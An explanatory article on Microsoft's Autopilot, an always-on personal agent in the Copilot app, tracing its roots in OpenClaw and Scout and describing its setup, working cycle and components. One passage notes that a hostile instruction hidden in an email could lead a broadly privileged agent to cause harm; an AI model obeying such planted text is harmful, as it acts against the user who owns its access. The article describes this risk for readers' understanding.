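# Autopilot, the always-on agent in Microsoft's Copilot app

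## What Autopilot is and where it came from

Autopilot is a feature of Microsoft's Copilot app that gives an office worker a personal AI agent. The worker gives the agent a name, a role and a goal, and it keeps working towards that goal without a new prompt for each step. It runs in Microsoft's cloud, so it continues after the worker shuts the laptop. Microsoft announced the feature on 25 September 2026 as the new form of an earlier agent, Scout, and began releasing it to early-access customers on 17 November. Microsoft's own description, *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), comes with video demonstrations and lists uses such as watching Teams channels for updates, tracking commitments, following up on conversations and driving projects that last for weeks.

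Microsoft 365 is the suite of office software in which an Autopilot does most of its work. It includes Outlook (email and calendars), Teams (chat and meetings), Word, Excel, PowerPoint, and OneDrive and SharePoint (file storage). Each subscribing organisation has its own tenant, a separate area within Microsoft's cloud with its own users, data and rules. Two law firms that both use Outlook, for example, cannot read each other's mail. An Autopilot works inside the tenant of its user's employer.

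The Copilot app is Microsoft's AI application for work. *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the three sections it has had since September, which are Home, Code and Autopilot. Home contains Word, Excel and PowerPoint, along with Chat, which answers requests, and Cowork, which takes on one delegated task at a time. Code lets people build small applications and dashboards by describing them in plain language.

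An AI agent is a system that can use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. If someone wants to arrange a meeting, a chatbot can draft the invitation, while an agent can also search the calendars, pick a time, send the invitation and read the replies, choosing each step based on the last. *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026) describes agents as "AI that can act on tasks on its own". Many agents start when a person asks for something and stop when the job is done. Autopilot runs continuously, an idea Microsoft took from a program written outside the company.

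### OpenClaw and Project Lobster

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent, so anyone can download, run and change its code. A solo developer created it, according to *How OpenClaw Could Transform Microsoft 365 Copilot* (The AI Economy, April 2026). It was first called Clawdbot, and *I Gave an AI Root Access to My Life* (Bordoloi, February 2026) reported that it became a sensation within days of its release.

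Root access, as in Bordoloi's title, means complete control over a computer, which explains much of both the excitement and the alarm. A personal agent is more useful the more it can get into its owner's email, calendar, files and browser and act there without being asked. With the same access, a mistake or a hostile instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email can do harm while the owner is asleep. Bordoloi saw both the promise of productivity and a "security nightmare" in the product. The concern remained nine months later, when Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, called the program very useful and placed it among the accounts with unusually broad powers that security staff have to guard most closely.

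Microsoft's interest began with Omar Shahine, an enthusiast and company veteran who had led Microsoft Word. He had a personal assistant called Lobster, which, according to Microsoft's history of the project, handles travel logistics, sends his family reminders and keeps the household organised. Shahine presented Lobster to the company's AI Accelerator group and was given a new job as the corporate vice president responsible for bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365. The project was called Project Lobster.

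Meanwhile, a second Microsoft employee, Jakob Werner, was working on Clawpilot, a desktop agent that anyone inside the company could use safely with company data. Thousands of colleagues downloaded it in a couple of weeks, and Werner soon joined Shahine's small team. Scout, the product later released to customers, appears to have developed directly from Clawpilot. An early user who writes the site A Guide to Cloud had run Clawpilot for months and recognised Scout as the "same app, same bones", with a new name and a stronger pitch to businesses.

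### Scout, the first of the "Autopilots"

At its Build developer conference in June 2026, Microsoft introduced a category of agents called "Autopilots" and the first product in it, Scout. Microsoft's launch post defined Autopilots as always-on agents that work autonomously on a person's behalf and have their own identity. Having an identity means that each agent has its own entry in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, so administrators can tell from the records which agent did what.

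Scout connected to Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint, which gave it access to a user's chats, email, calendar and contacts. It got context from Work IQ, Microsoft's system for finding the emails, meetings, files and contacts that matter to a task. A desktop app also gave Scout access to the browser, files on the computer and outside software. Most of Microsoft's examples were coordination chores, such as finding a meeting time across time zones, preparing material for the meeting, blocking out hours before a deadline and detecting that a decision had stalled. Microsoft also reported that the version its employees used was already taking on coordination and identifying risks earlier, but gave no figures.

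The accounts from June conflict on where Scout ran. In the launch post, Microsoft described an agent that worked across cloud, desktop and web. TechCrunch's report, *Microsoft launches Scout, an OpenClaw-inspired personal assistant*, placed it in the cloud. But the IT services firm itelio, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, republished a Microsoft notice telling administrators that the app ran locally on the user's device and used the user's identity. Both points contradict the launch post.

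The most likely explanation is that there were two Scouts. Microsoft was offering one to a select group of customers in a private preview and another, more widely, through its Frontier program, which lets customers test unfinished Copilot features. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ (2026) said that the private preview was a cloud-based agent, while the Frontier version used the owner's hardware and needed the device to be on. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it fits what Microsoft wrote in both places and would also explain the two descriptions of identity.

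The Frontier version is the better documented of the two. Microsoft described it as a desktop application that could read and write files, run commands on the computer, operate a browser and query Microsoft 365 data, pausing for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email. It was "always-on" because of a fairly simple feature called heartbeat mode. The user wrote a prompt, such as an instruction to sort the inbox or check for calendar clashes, and Scout ran it again every 15 minutes, 30 minutes, hour or two hours. The user also chose the days and hours when the heartbeat ran, and set separate permissions for work done in their absence. Users could also set up automations, each with its own prompt and its own trigger, which was either a fixed time, such as every Monday at nine, or a condition the user had defined. All of this depended on the user's own computer, and Microsoft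 offered no phone version because Scout needed access to a computer's files and commands.

To use Scout, an organisation had to join the Frontier program and set policies in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices. An administrator then had to switch Scout on, as it was off by default, and sign an attestation. According to the notice that itelio republished, the attestation was needed because some data left Microsoft 365, as part of the AI processing went through GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform for software developers. Each user needed Windows 11 or a reasonably recent Mac, a Microsoft 365 licence and, according to Microsoft's setup guide, a Business or Enterprise licence for GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant. Few office workers outside software teams have a reason to hold a GitHub Copilot licence. Together with the command-line features, this requirement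 suggests that the June version suited technical staff much better than the people whose meetings it was meant to organise.

### How much of it is OpenClaw

Microsoft has described the link to OpenClaw in several ways. It called Scout "powered by OpenClaw open-source technology" in the launch post and "built on" that technology in the notice to administrators. In its answers to common questions about Scout, Microsoft named the GitHub Copilot SDK (a toolkit for building on GitHub's assistant) and did not mention OpenClaw. In its history of Project Lobster, it described Clawpilot as only "inspired by" OpenClaw.

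Journalists also differed on whether Scout was built on OpenClaw or only inspired by it. OODA Loop's *Microsoft unveils Scout, an autonomous AI agent built on OpenClaw* described Scout as "based on the OpenClaw agent framework", while TechCrunch's headline called it "OpenClaw-inspired". Both descriptions could be right if Scout combined OpenClaw code with GitHub's toolkit, or if the cloud and desktop versions used different underlying code. Microsoft also announced in June that it was contributing code to OpenClaw itself, so that organisations running the program could check whether their set-up met their own security and compliance rules.

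All of these statements concern Scout or its predecessor. The claim about Autopilot is weaker. Constantin, relaying a report by the technology site GeekWire, wrote that it "grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw". The summary at the top of Microsoft's November introduction covers the agent's identity, computing and plugins but names no underlying framework. Microsoft has said plainly that Scout used OpenClaw technology, and Autopilot is Scout's successor, but it is unclear how much OpenClaw code remains in Autopilot.

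### From Scout to Autopilot

Microsoft renamed Scout to Autopilot when it rebuilt the Copilot app around the agent. Chief executive Satya Nadella had promised a Copilot "super app" at Build in June, and over the summer the company merged its business and consumer Copilot products (Niiranen, 2026, *Copilot as a platform*). Executives showed the new app to corporate customers on 23 September. Two days later Jared Spataro, chief marketing officer for AI at Work, announced it publicly in a post called "Introducing the new Copilot with Home, Code, and Autopilot".

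The merger was partly a response to what Herrera described as a sprawling collection of Copilot products, which critics said confused customers. After about four years of trying to win both consumers and businesses, Microsoft was now aiming its most capable AI at businesses, which already buy its workplace software. Annie Pearl, a corporate vice president for Copilot, told Herrera that the company wanted "an all-in-one productivity suite" in which people could ask questions, delegate complex work, build software and hand tasks to a personal agent.

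Microsoft was also under commercial pressure. The AI Economy had written in April about the company's struggles to get enterprise customers to pay for Copilot. *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI* (Bishop, 2026) presented the September launch as a new push to boost adoption while Anthropic and OpenAI moved into office work. *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026) relayed Microsoft's own explanation, that the app connects the tools people use today with the capabilities they will need next. The commercial explanation accounts for more, in particular why the company would fold a consumer product into one built for work. Consumers can still use the app, either in a free version or as individual subscribers.

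For Scout, the rebuilding meant a move off the user's desk. The IT blogger rquickenden (2026), in *New Copilot*, still glossed Scout on the day of the announcement as "local machine running AI". The agent that Microsoft announced that day lives in the cloud, with its own memory and workspace. Compared with the Frontier version of Scout, the main differences are these:

| | Scout, Frontier version (June 2026) | Autopilot (September to November 2026) |
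|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's Windows or Mac computer | Dedicated computing in Microsoft's cloud |
| When the user's computer is off | It stops | It keeps working |
| Whose identity it uses | The user's | Its own, in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for governing agents |
| Where the user reaches it | A separate desktop app | The Copilot app, Teams and Outlook |
| How the organisation pays for its work | Through GitHub Copilot | Through usage-based billing, a charge for the work the agent does |

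The change was more gradual than it looks in the table. If the Reddit user was right, some private-preview customers had a cloud-based Scout in June, and Microsoft made that version the product in September. An Autopilot can also still use local computers, since Microsoft lets administrators choose whether its sessions run only in the cloud or also on company-managed devices.

The Frontier Scout's heartbeat ran on a laptop and stopped when the laptop slept, so the agent could watch an inbox during working hours and not much longer. An agent with its own computing in the cloud can pick up a supplier's reply at three in the morning. The move to the cloud also lets an IT department supervise the agent, which Microsoft needed if large companies were to accept it. Constantin quotes Jacob Andreou, the executive vice president in charge of Copilot, as saying that the autonomy and flexibility of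 a good long-running agent are also what make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

### Three uses of one name

In June, Microsoft used "Autopilots" for a category of agents that included Scout. Since September, "Autopilot" has been the name of a single feature of the Copilot app, and "an Autopilot" is the agent that a user sets up there, usually under a name the user chooses. Articles from the summer that mention Microsoft's Autopilots are therefore about Scout or about agents that Microsoft expected to follow it. Even people who write about Microsoft professionally have had trouble with the new name. *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (rquickenden, 2026), for example, introduced the product in November as "Microsoft Copilot Autopilot" with "Copilot" struck out.

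Windows Autopilot is a separate, older Microsoft service that sets up company computers. When an employee unpacks a new laptop and signs in with a work account, the service installs the employer's settings and applications. It has no AI agent and no connection with Scout or OpenClaw. The two Autopilot names are still likely to appear together in IT departments, because administrators run Windows Autopilot through Intune, the same service they had to configure before anyone could use Scout.

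## How Autopilot differs from Chat and Cowork

The three modes differ mainly in how much work the user delegates. A Chat user asks for something and gets an answer at once. A Cowork user hands over a whole piece of work and comes back for the result. An Autopilot takes on a continuing responsibility and keeps working on it in the background "over days or weeks", according to rquickenden. This comparison does not cover the app's Code section.

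| | Chat | Cowork | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the work | A question or request | A description of the result wanted, a schedule or an event | A goal or routine, then any news that affects it |
| What the user hands over | One request at a time | One job of several steps | A continuing responsibility |
| How long it lasts | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Days or weeks |
| If the user is away | It waits for the next prompt | It continues until it needs an answer or approval | It continues until it needs a decision |
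| What remains afterwards | The conversation | The conversation and the finished files | A lasting memory of priorities, preferences and earlier work |
| Who else can address it | Normally nobody | Normally nobody | Colleagues, if enabled |
| When it ends | With each answer | When the task succeeds or fails, or the user cancels it | No fixed end |

The Autopilot column is the least certain because it comes from announcements and demonstrations of a product in early access, while Chat and Cowork are generally available. Nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use Cowork, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), although that figure doesn't show how many of their employees do.

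### Chat and Cowork

Microsoft's training guide *Choose the right AI tool for the job* describes Chat as a conversation in which the user steers every turn. A single request can involve a lot of work, such as researching a company or finding trends in a spreadsheet, but Chat then stops, and the user reads the result and decides what to ask next.

The guide describes Cowork as an assignment. In one of its examples, a user asks for help preparing everything needed for Thursday's quarterly business review. Cowork plans the steps and works through them across email, files, calendar and Teams, whereas in Chat the user would have to ask for the figures, the slides and the covering email separately. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that a prompt that has turned into a long list of steps probably belongs in Cowork.

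Cowork shows each step in the conversation as it works, and the user can interrupt, add information, pause the task or cancel it. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* explains that Cowork asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. The user can approve one action or tell Cowork not to ask again about similar actions in the same conversation. If Cowork lacks information, it offers possible answers to choose from. A task list shows which jobs are in progress, waiting for input, done or failed.

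Cowork can also keep working after the user leaves. Its tasks run in a protected area of the cloud and continue as the user moves between devices, according to Pulse 2.0's *Microsoft*, a news report on Cowork's introduction. So the ability to work with the laptop shut, which Microsoft advertises as a feature of Autopilot, does not by itself distinguish the two. The exception is some web tasks, for which Cowork uses the Edge browser on the user's machine and the sites where the user is already signed in. Those tasks presumably stop when the machine does. An Autopilot can use a Remote Computer, a machine in the cloud with its own browser.

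### Home and its routing

Home, which Microsoft made generally available on 17 November 2026, puts Chat and Cowork behind one prompt box. The two modes share a history, so a user can find a meeting summary from Chat in the same list as a larger Cowork job.

A setting called Auto chooses an AI model for each request and decides how much effort the model should put in. The models come from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and users can still pick one themselves if their employer allows it. Auto may also recommend a change of mode. According to Microsoft's *Home* (2026), it does so when a request in Chat looks like complex work that the user would do better to delegate. The suggestion appears on a card, and if the user accepts, Copilot carries over the prompt and the relevant parts of the conversation.

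The user has to agree before anything moves. Cost is a likely reason, since organisations pay for Cowork by use. Spataro (2026) hints at this in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, writing that the transfer helps deliver the outcome "with the right level of investment".

Once a task is in Cowork, Auto can also split it among subagents, helper agents that each handle one part. If the task is to analyze five competitors, five subagents could each research one company at the same time, and Cowork would combine their findings into a single brief. Microsoft released this feature to Frontier customers in November.

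Passing work to an Autopilot is less automatic than moving it from Chat to Cowork. Users can give their Autopilot work by chatting with it from Home, where they can also follow its activity. They can also mention it by name in a Teams conversation. But the recommendation card that Microsoft announced covers only the move to Cowork, and Microsoft does not appear to have described a similar way to transfer a conversation or a half-finished Cowork task to an Autopilot with its context intact. A user would probably have to restate the goal and point the Autopilot to the files, which should be easy enough because Cowork saves its files in OneDrive and an Autopilot can access OneDrive. It is also unclear whether an Autopilot can delegate to Cowork. Microsoft mentions plugins that connect an Autopilot to "other agents" but does not name them.

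### An illustration: renewing a supplier contract

The behaviour in this invented example follows Microsoft's descriptions. An office manager looks after her company's cleaning contract, which ends on 31 March. The contract renews for another year unless the company gives 60 days' notice, by 30 January. It is now early December.

She first asks Chat when the contract ends and how much notice the company must give. Chat finds the contract among her files and replies with the two dates and the renewal clause. She then asks how much the price rose last year, and Chat answers that too. Chat has done what she asked, so it will not remind her of the January deadline after she closes the app.

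A week later, two rival cleaning firms have sent her quotes. She asks Cowork to compare both with the current contract, put the prices and terms in a spreadsheet, write a one-page recommendation and arrange a half-hour meeting with the finance manager. Cowork finds the emails and the contract and asks whether to include window cleaning, which only one of the quotes covers. It then creates the two documents and shows her the meeting invitation before sending it. Cowork marks the task as done within the hour. If one of the firms lowers its price the following week, the spreadsheet will show the old price until she asks for an update.

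With an Autopilot, she could hand over the whole renewal by writing, "Make sure we decide on the cleaning contract before 30 January, and keep finance informed." The Autopilot would prepare a similar comparison, but it would also watch for replies and revise the figures when the lower price arrived. It might remind the finance manager about an unanswered question, and he could ask it for an update in Teams while she was on holiday. In mid-January it could set out the options and ask her to choose. After the decision, the same Autopilot could check that the new supplier's paperwork arrived, and next year it might still be able to explain why the company had turned down the cheaper firm.

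Microsoft's demonstration video contains a similar case. Its examples include the goal of keeping a procurement process on track, and an Autopilot that flags a supplier's purchase order with a deadline and lists the possible actions. The 41-second segment on flagged approvals and deadlines shows that the feature exists, but it is too short to show whether an Autopilot would track a contract for two months, notice the one email that matters and otherwise leave the finance manager alone.

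### How firm the boundaries are

Cowork is fairly easy to tell apart from Chat in practice, even though Chat can also take some actions. It is harder to tell apart from Autopilot. Microsoft's training guide recommends Cowork for work that may need to "continue across time", check in with the user or run on a recurring schedule, which could also describe Autopilot. The guide compares Chat, Cowork and single-purpose agents, such as one that answers questions about staff benefits. It does not mention Autopilot, so it doesn't help users choose between Autopilot and Cowork.

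#### Automations

The overlap is greatest in Automations, a separate item in Home's navigation pane. Microsoft's October update (2026) explained that an automation runs a Cowork task at a set time or when a particular event occurs. The event can be an email of a certain type or a mention in Teams. Classmethod's hands-on guide, *I tried setting up scheduled tasks in Copilot Cowork*, describes how Cowork builds the schedule from an ordinary chat message, so the user doesn't have to fill in a form. Braintree, an IT firm, advises users to start with one trigger that they already deal with by hand and to check the first few runs.

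An Autopilot's routines, the recurring jobs a user assigns to it, look much like Cowork's scheduled prompts. Microsoft's example for Cowork is a briefing every morning at nine, and one of its examples for Autopilot is a daily email on the status of a product launch. Either mode could plausibly do both jobs. Cowork's automations also resemble those of the June version of Scout, so part of what made Scout "always-on" is now available without an Autopilot.

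An Autopilot should add continuity between runs. An automation could check every Monday for news from the cleaning company and report what it found. An Autopilot, if its memory works as described, would also have a record of the two reminders it had already sent the finance manager, and might suggest asking his deputy. The size of this advantage depends on how much an automation carries over from previous runs, which Microsoft's descriptions don't specify. For a report that needs the same steps every week, an automation is probably enough.

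#### The Today view and suggested tasks

Like Autopilot, the Today view in Home acts without a prompt. It gathers what needs attention from email, calendar, Teams, meetings and Cowork tasks, and prepares drafts and proposals for the user to review and approve. Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that Microsoft planned a private preview of Today for October and expected to bring the view to Outlook and Teams as well. By mid-November the preview covered the Copilot app and Outlook, and Microsoft warned that the design could still change.

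This closely resembles one of Microsoft's demonstrations of Autopilot. On stage in November, according to rquickenden, an Autopilot drafted 40 replies to Teams messages and ranked them by priority for its user to edit. A worker looking at the drafts might not be able to tell which feature had produced them. The difference should appear after the user approves a draft. Microsoft describes Today as a place to review and approve, while an Autopilot is meant to keep following the conversation after the message is sent and follow up if no one answers.

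Cowork now suggests tasks too, through proactive recommendations that Microsoft released to Frontier customers in November. It uses email, meetings and Teams chats to propose what to delegate next, such as preparing for tomorrow's customer call. The suggestions appear below the prompt box, and Cowork starts only when the user picks one. An Autopilot doesn't need the user to select each task, because the user has already approved its goal and plan.

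#### Memory and colleagues

The modes differ less in memory than the table implies. Projects, another feature of Home, keep related chats, tasks, files and instructions together, so neither Chat nor Cowork has to start from nothing each time. Workspaces do something similar for teams. In its November update, Microsoft (2026) announced that Copilot could remember working preferences and recurring instructions in a Workspace, and could point out recent changes and unresolved items. A team could keep its notes on the cleaning contract in a Workspace and see that the notice deadline was still open. Autopilot's claimed advantage is that its memory extends across conversations, projects and routines, and that it acts on what it remembers.

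The clearest difference is that an Autopilot has its own account, mailbox and files, whereas Cowork acts through the user's account. Colleagues can therefore deal with an Autopilot directly. The finance manager could ask it how the comparison was going, but with a Cowork task he would have to ask the office manager. It is not clear who decides whether colleagues may use an Autopilot this way. Microsoft writes only that it can work with teammates "when enabled", which rquickenden takes to be the user's choice. Autopilot can also work with files on the user's computer, which Microsoft says Cowork cannot do.

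## How an Autopilot is set up and keeps working

To create an Autopilot, a user has to open the Copilot app and select "Create your Autopilot". The employer must already have set up usage-based billing and given the user access. Copilot doesn't create an Autopilot unasked. In the September announcement that Gibson reprinted, Microsoft promised that Copilot would soon pick the right mode for each request, but the modes it listed were Chat, Cowork and Code.

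Microsoft explains the process in a short introductory article of 20 November, which includes a video demonstration by Adam Sheppard, Autopilot's principal product manager. The article lists the parts of the system and briefly describes what each one does. It gives much less detail about how they work together, so some of the mechanism has to be inferred from Scout and similar agents.

### From a name to an approved plan

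The user first picks a look for the agent, names it and chooses from a list of suggested goals. Colleagues may later use the name to call on the agent in Teams. Microsoft's demonstration agent seems to have kept the name Sebastian when the product changed. WeRSM's *Microsoft Scout Turns The AI Assistant Into A Persistent Work Companion* says the agent had that name when TechCrunch saw Scout in June, and rquickenden reports that an Autopilot called Sebastian appeared on stage in November.

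The Autopilot then maps the user's commitments (such as an emailed promise to send figures by Friday), collaborators (the people the user deals with most) and work patterns (such as keeping Monday mornings free of meetings). This saves the user from describing the job in writing. With the Frontier version of Scout, users wrote the prompts for its regular checks themselves.

The Autopilot proposes a plan based on this map and starts work once the user approves. Sheppard completes the setup in about a minute and a half of video. Reading the plan carefully would take longer, but it is probably the best use of a new user's time, because the agent will act on any misunderstanding until somebody corrects it.

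The map can only reflect work that leaves traces in Microsoft 365. Someone who makes most agreements by phone will get an incomplete map, and someone who recently changed jobs may get one that mainly describes their old job. Users will quickly spot a finished project that is still on the plan, but will find it harder to notice a missing one. The article doesn't specify how detailed the plan is, or whether users can edit individual lines or only accept or reject the whole plan.

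According to WeRSM, Scout's users gave it continuing feedback on the tasks they wanted it to automate. Autopilot users will presumably need to do the same in the first weeks after setup.

### Goals and routines

Users direct an Autopilot by writing goals and routines in plain language. A routine is recurring work, like the daily launch email. A goal is a result to reach or a state to maintain. Microsoft's examples include keeping a procurement process on track and staying ahead of commitments.

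When a user sets a goal instead of a routine, the agent has to decide most of what to do and when. For example, to stay ahead of someone's commitments, an Autopilot has to decide which statements in their emails count as promises and how many days before a deadline to alert them. rquickenden gives a similarly open instruction, "Keep me on top of the things that need my attention this week." He suggests that an Autopilot could respond by monitoring activity, tracking commitments, preparing material and raising decisions, though he is describing what he expects and not reporting a test.

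A failed goal is also harder to notice than a failed routine. If the daily status email doesn't arrive, the people who expect it will notice. But if an Autopilot managing a procurement process overlooks an email from the supplier, the user sees no activity, just as they would in a quiet week. A cautious user could attach a routine to each important goal, such as a message every Friday listing the open items, what the agent did about each one and what it is waiting for.

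Exact wording helps too, because a phrase like "on track" could refer to the schedule, the budget or the supplier's paperwork. An instruction like "Get three quotes by 10 January and tell me if any is above last year's price" gives the agent something it can check.

### The working cycle

Once the user has approved the plan, the Autopilot repeats a cycle of noticing something, gathering the background, acting or asking, and recording the result. Suppose the office manager with the cleaning contract has an Autopilot, and one of the rival cleaning firms emails a lower price at six in the evening, after she has gone home.

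#### Noticing the email

An Autopilot can start work when the user writes to it, a colleague mentions it in a Teams conversation, or a routine is due. It can also respond to a message that isn't addressed to it, such as the cleaning firm's email, which matters only because of a goal the office manager set weeks earlier.

One of two common ways to build this is to check at regular intervals, as Scout did with its heartbeat. If the agent checked every half hour, the email could wait up to 30 minutes, and most checks would find nothing worth doing.

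The other way is for each new message to start the agent. *Autopilots* (Baeke, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. Baeke built it from Microsoft's sample code on Foundry, the company's platform for developers, so it is related to the Copilot feature but is not the feature itself. People can email the agent, chat with it in Teams or mention it in a comment on a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file, and it replies in the same place. This approach is faster, but an agent that watches a whole inbox would have to judge every message, including newsletters.

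Microsoft's article doesn't specify which method Autopilot uses. It may well need both, because in office work it can be very important to notice when something hasn't happened. If the finance manager never answers a question, no message arrives to start the agent, so it needs a timer or a regular review of open items to follow up.

#### Finding the background and choosing tools

In the email, the firm says only that it can now offer a better rate. To make sense of this, the Autopilot needs the earlier quote, the current contract, the comparison spreadsheet and the finance manager's question about window cleaning. The Work IQ component looks for these, and the agent's memory should add that a decision is due by 30 January.

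An AI model then decides what to do and which tools to use. It could update the spreadsheet with its Excel skill, look up the firm in the company's supplier database through a plugin, or open the firm's website on the Remote Computer. The article doesn't explain how an Autopilot chooses when more than one of these would work. A plugin is usually safer because it exchanges data in a fixed format, while an agent in a browser has to interpret a page designed for people.

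#### Returning to the user

The office manager finds the updated comparison in the morning. According to A Guide to Cloud, Scout contacted its user when it had finished, when it needed approval, and when a scheduled check had found a change worth reporting. In Microsoft's examples, Autopilot similarly flags deliveries and purchase orders that need a decision, and checks with the user before it submits an expense report.

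Much of Autopilot's value depends on how well it judges when to interrupt its user. Asking about everything gives the user too many messages to answer, but an agent that asks too rarely will eventually send something its user would have stopped. rquickenden's account of the 40 reply drafts shows one compromise, an editable queue of decisions that the user can review in one sitting. But 40 drafts is still a lot to read, and a hurried user might approve the last 20 without looking closely.

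The article covers what happens when an Autopilot asks for a decision, but not what it does if the user doesn't answer. For example, if the office manager is ill in the last week of January, a good assistant would remind her, then try her deputy.

#### Recording what happened

Before the cycle starts again, the agent has to store enough information to avoid repeating itself. That would include the new price, a note that it has told the office manager, and any correction she made. Without this record, it might report the same email the next morning or remind the finance manager twice in a day.

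### The parts of the system

Six components carry out this cycle. The weaknesses described below are inferred from how each component works, not from tests of Autopilot.

| Component | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Work IQ | A task or question | The emails, meetings, files and contacts that bear on it |
| Memory | Preferences, feedback and the results of earlier work | Background for the next piece of work |
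| Cloud computing | The tasks the user has assigned | Processing at any hour |
| Remote Computer | An instruction and a website | A completed form, or information from the site |
| Plugins | A request to another service or agent | Data from that service, or a change made in it |
| Skills | Source material and an instruction | A document, workbook or design |

#### Work IQ

An AI model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and processing text costs money. It can't read ten years of someone's email every time a new message arrives, so something has to select the few dozen items that matter. According to Spataro, Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and its customers add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files every week. An Autopilot works within one tenant, so it has access to only a tiny part of this,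 but even a medium-sized company has far more data than a model can read.

Spataro argues that a model needs more than access to the data, and that the hard part is working out what is relevant to the task. He writes that Work IQ recognises what the user is looking for and what it can ignore, and that its answers are more accurate and efficient than those from traditional data connections. This is Microsoft's own assessment of Work IQ across Copilot, and it may not fully apply to Autopilot. In Chat, a person has just typed a question and will read the answer, whereas an Autopilot often has to write its own query overnight, from a goal the user set weeks earlier.

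Work IQ can return the wrong material or miss the right material. It might return last year's cleaning contract instead of the current one, which has almost the same title and wording. Or it might miss that the finance manager agreed to a higher budget, because he did so in a corridor conversation that nobody recorded. In Chat, the user would probably notice the wrong contract in the answer and ask again. An Autopilot might repeat the mistake in a spreadsheet, an email to the supplier and its own notes before anyone checks its work.

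#### Memory

An Autopilot is supposed to remember how a user works as well as old conversations. Omar Shahine, who led Scout, told journalists that users were "codifying those patterns into memories and skills that persist in their agent." For example, a memory might be that the office manager wants prices without tax, and a skill might be the way she lays out a comparison. Shahine said that over time the agent becomes more capable, understands the user better and gains more freedom to use its judgement.

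A Guide to Cloud found that Scout kept its memory in a file called m-memory.json, next to a folder for the user's skills. JSON is a plain-text format, so a user could in principle have opened the file and read what the agent had recorded. Autopilot runs in the cloud, and the November article doesn't specify where Autopilot's memories are stored, how long they are kept, or whether the user can inspect and correct them.

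Those details matter because memories become outdated. If the office manager tells her Autopilot in December to copy the finance manager on everything, and he moves to another department in February, the instruction is wrong although nobody has changed it. An agent can also draw too broad a conclusion from one event. If she declines a Friday meeting because of a dentist's appointment, the agent may infer that she doesn't take meetings on Fridays. She would correct a human assistant who made this mistake, but the agent may stop offering Fridays without telling her, and she may never find out why.

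It is too early to know how common such errors are. By early December, Frontier customers had been able to use Autopilot for less than three weeks, which is not long enough for many memories to go out of date. A private preview had begun earlier.

Microsoft is also inconsistent about how it distinguishes memory from Work IQ. Its November article treats Work IQ as something an Autopilot connects to. A guide for developers describes Work IQ more broadly, as the system behind Microsoft's agents' reasoning, tool use and "persistent memory of how your teams work". An Autopilot may therefore draw on two kinds of memory, one about its user and one about the organisation, and correcting the first might not affect the second.

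#### Cloud computing

Although Autopilot is called "always-on" and its cloud computing is available at any hour, the agent probably works in separate stretches and is otherwise idle. Microsoft's reports for administrators show trends in "sessions", and running an AI model without a break would be expensive and mostly pointless. The article doesn't specify how much computing capacity an Autopilot has, how long a session lasts or how many tasks one Autopilot can handle at once.

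Running in the cloud solves Scout's problem with sleeping laptops, but the agent can't open a spreadsheet that exists only on the user's desktop. It may also be unable to reach an old internal system that accepts connections only from the office network. Employers can also allow sessions on company-managed devices, which should help in both cases, but that work again depends on the device being switched on.

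#### The Remote Computer

Many of the systems office workers use, such as expense tools, travel booking and supplier portals, are websites. If one has no plugin, an Autopilot can use it through the browser on its Remote Computer. In Microsoft's demonstration, the Autopilot collects receipts from the user's inbox and types the line items into an expense application.

Agents that operate browsers generally work in small steps. The agent looks at the page, either as a picture or through the underlying code, decides where to click or what to type, does it, and looks again to see what changed. An expense report with 12 receipts and five fields for each requires at least 60 entries, and the agent has to get every one right.

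This makes the Remote Computer flexible but also rather fragile. A website's owner can change it at any time. If the expense application moves the tax field or adds a compulsory project code, a person will adapt. An agent may adapt too, stop and ask for help, or put the tax in the wrong box. Putting the tax in the wrong box is the worst outcome, since the form may still look complete. Dates can also cause errors, because 4/3 means 4 March in London and 3 April in New York. The agent checks with the user before it submits the report, so the user can catch such errors by comparing the entries with the receipts.

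Signing in is another obstacle. A computer in the cloud starts without the sign-ins that Cowork can use in the user's own browser, and many business sites require a code from the user's phone. The article doesn't describe how an Autopilot signs in to these sites. If it needs the user's help each time a session expires, a job it could have done overnight will wait until morning.

#### Plugins

Microsoft says a plugin can connect an Autopilot to Work IQ, other agents, and business services from Microsoft and other companies. With a plugin for a sales database, for instance, the Autopilot could look up a customer's last order or add a note to the customer's record without opening the database's website.

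Scout had a settings file for MCP servers, according to A Guide to Cloud. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that lets an AI model use outside tools and data. The November article doesn't cover whether Autopilot's plugins use MCP. If they do, companies could connect Autopilot to the many services that already support the standard.

A plugin can fail because a password or permission expires, the service goes down, or the plugin covers only some of what the website can do. These failures usually produce an error message, so the agent has a chance to notice them. Connections to other agents are riskier because another agent can return a wrong answer that looks as confident and well written as a correct one.

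#### Skills

A plugin gives an Autopilot access to a service, and a skill gives it a method for producing something. Skills let it create Word documents, Excel workbooks and designs in Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. WeRSM reports that Scout came with skills for managing a calendar and drafting meeting agendas.

Skills can also contain an organisation's own methods. In the announcement that Gibson reprinted, Microsoft describes them as reusable workflows for particular roles and gives financial skills in Excel and legal skills in Word as examples. Spataro announced more plugins and skills in November for sales, customer service, finance and legal teams. Both statements are about Copilot in general, so some of these plugins and skills may not work with Autopilot.

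A skill can turn poor material into a document that looks finished. If the Autopilot has retrieved the old cleaning contract, its Excel skill will produce a tidy comparison with the wrong prices. The skill itself may also be out of date, for example if it follows last year's template for board papers.

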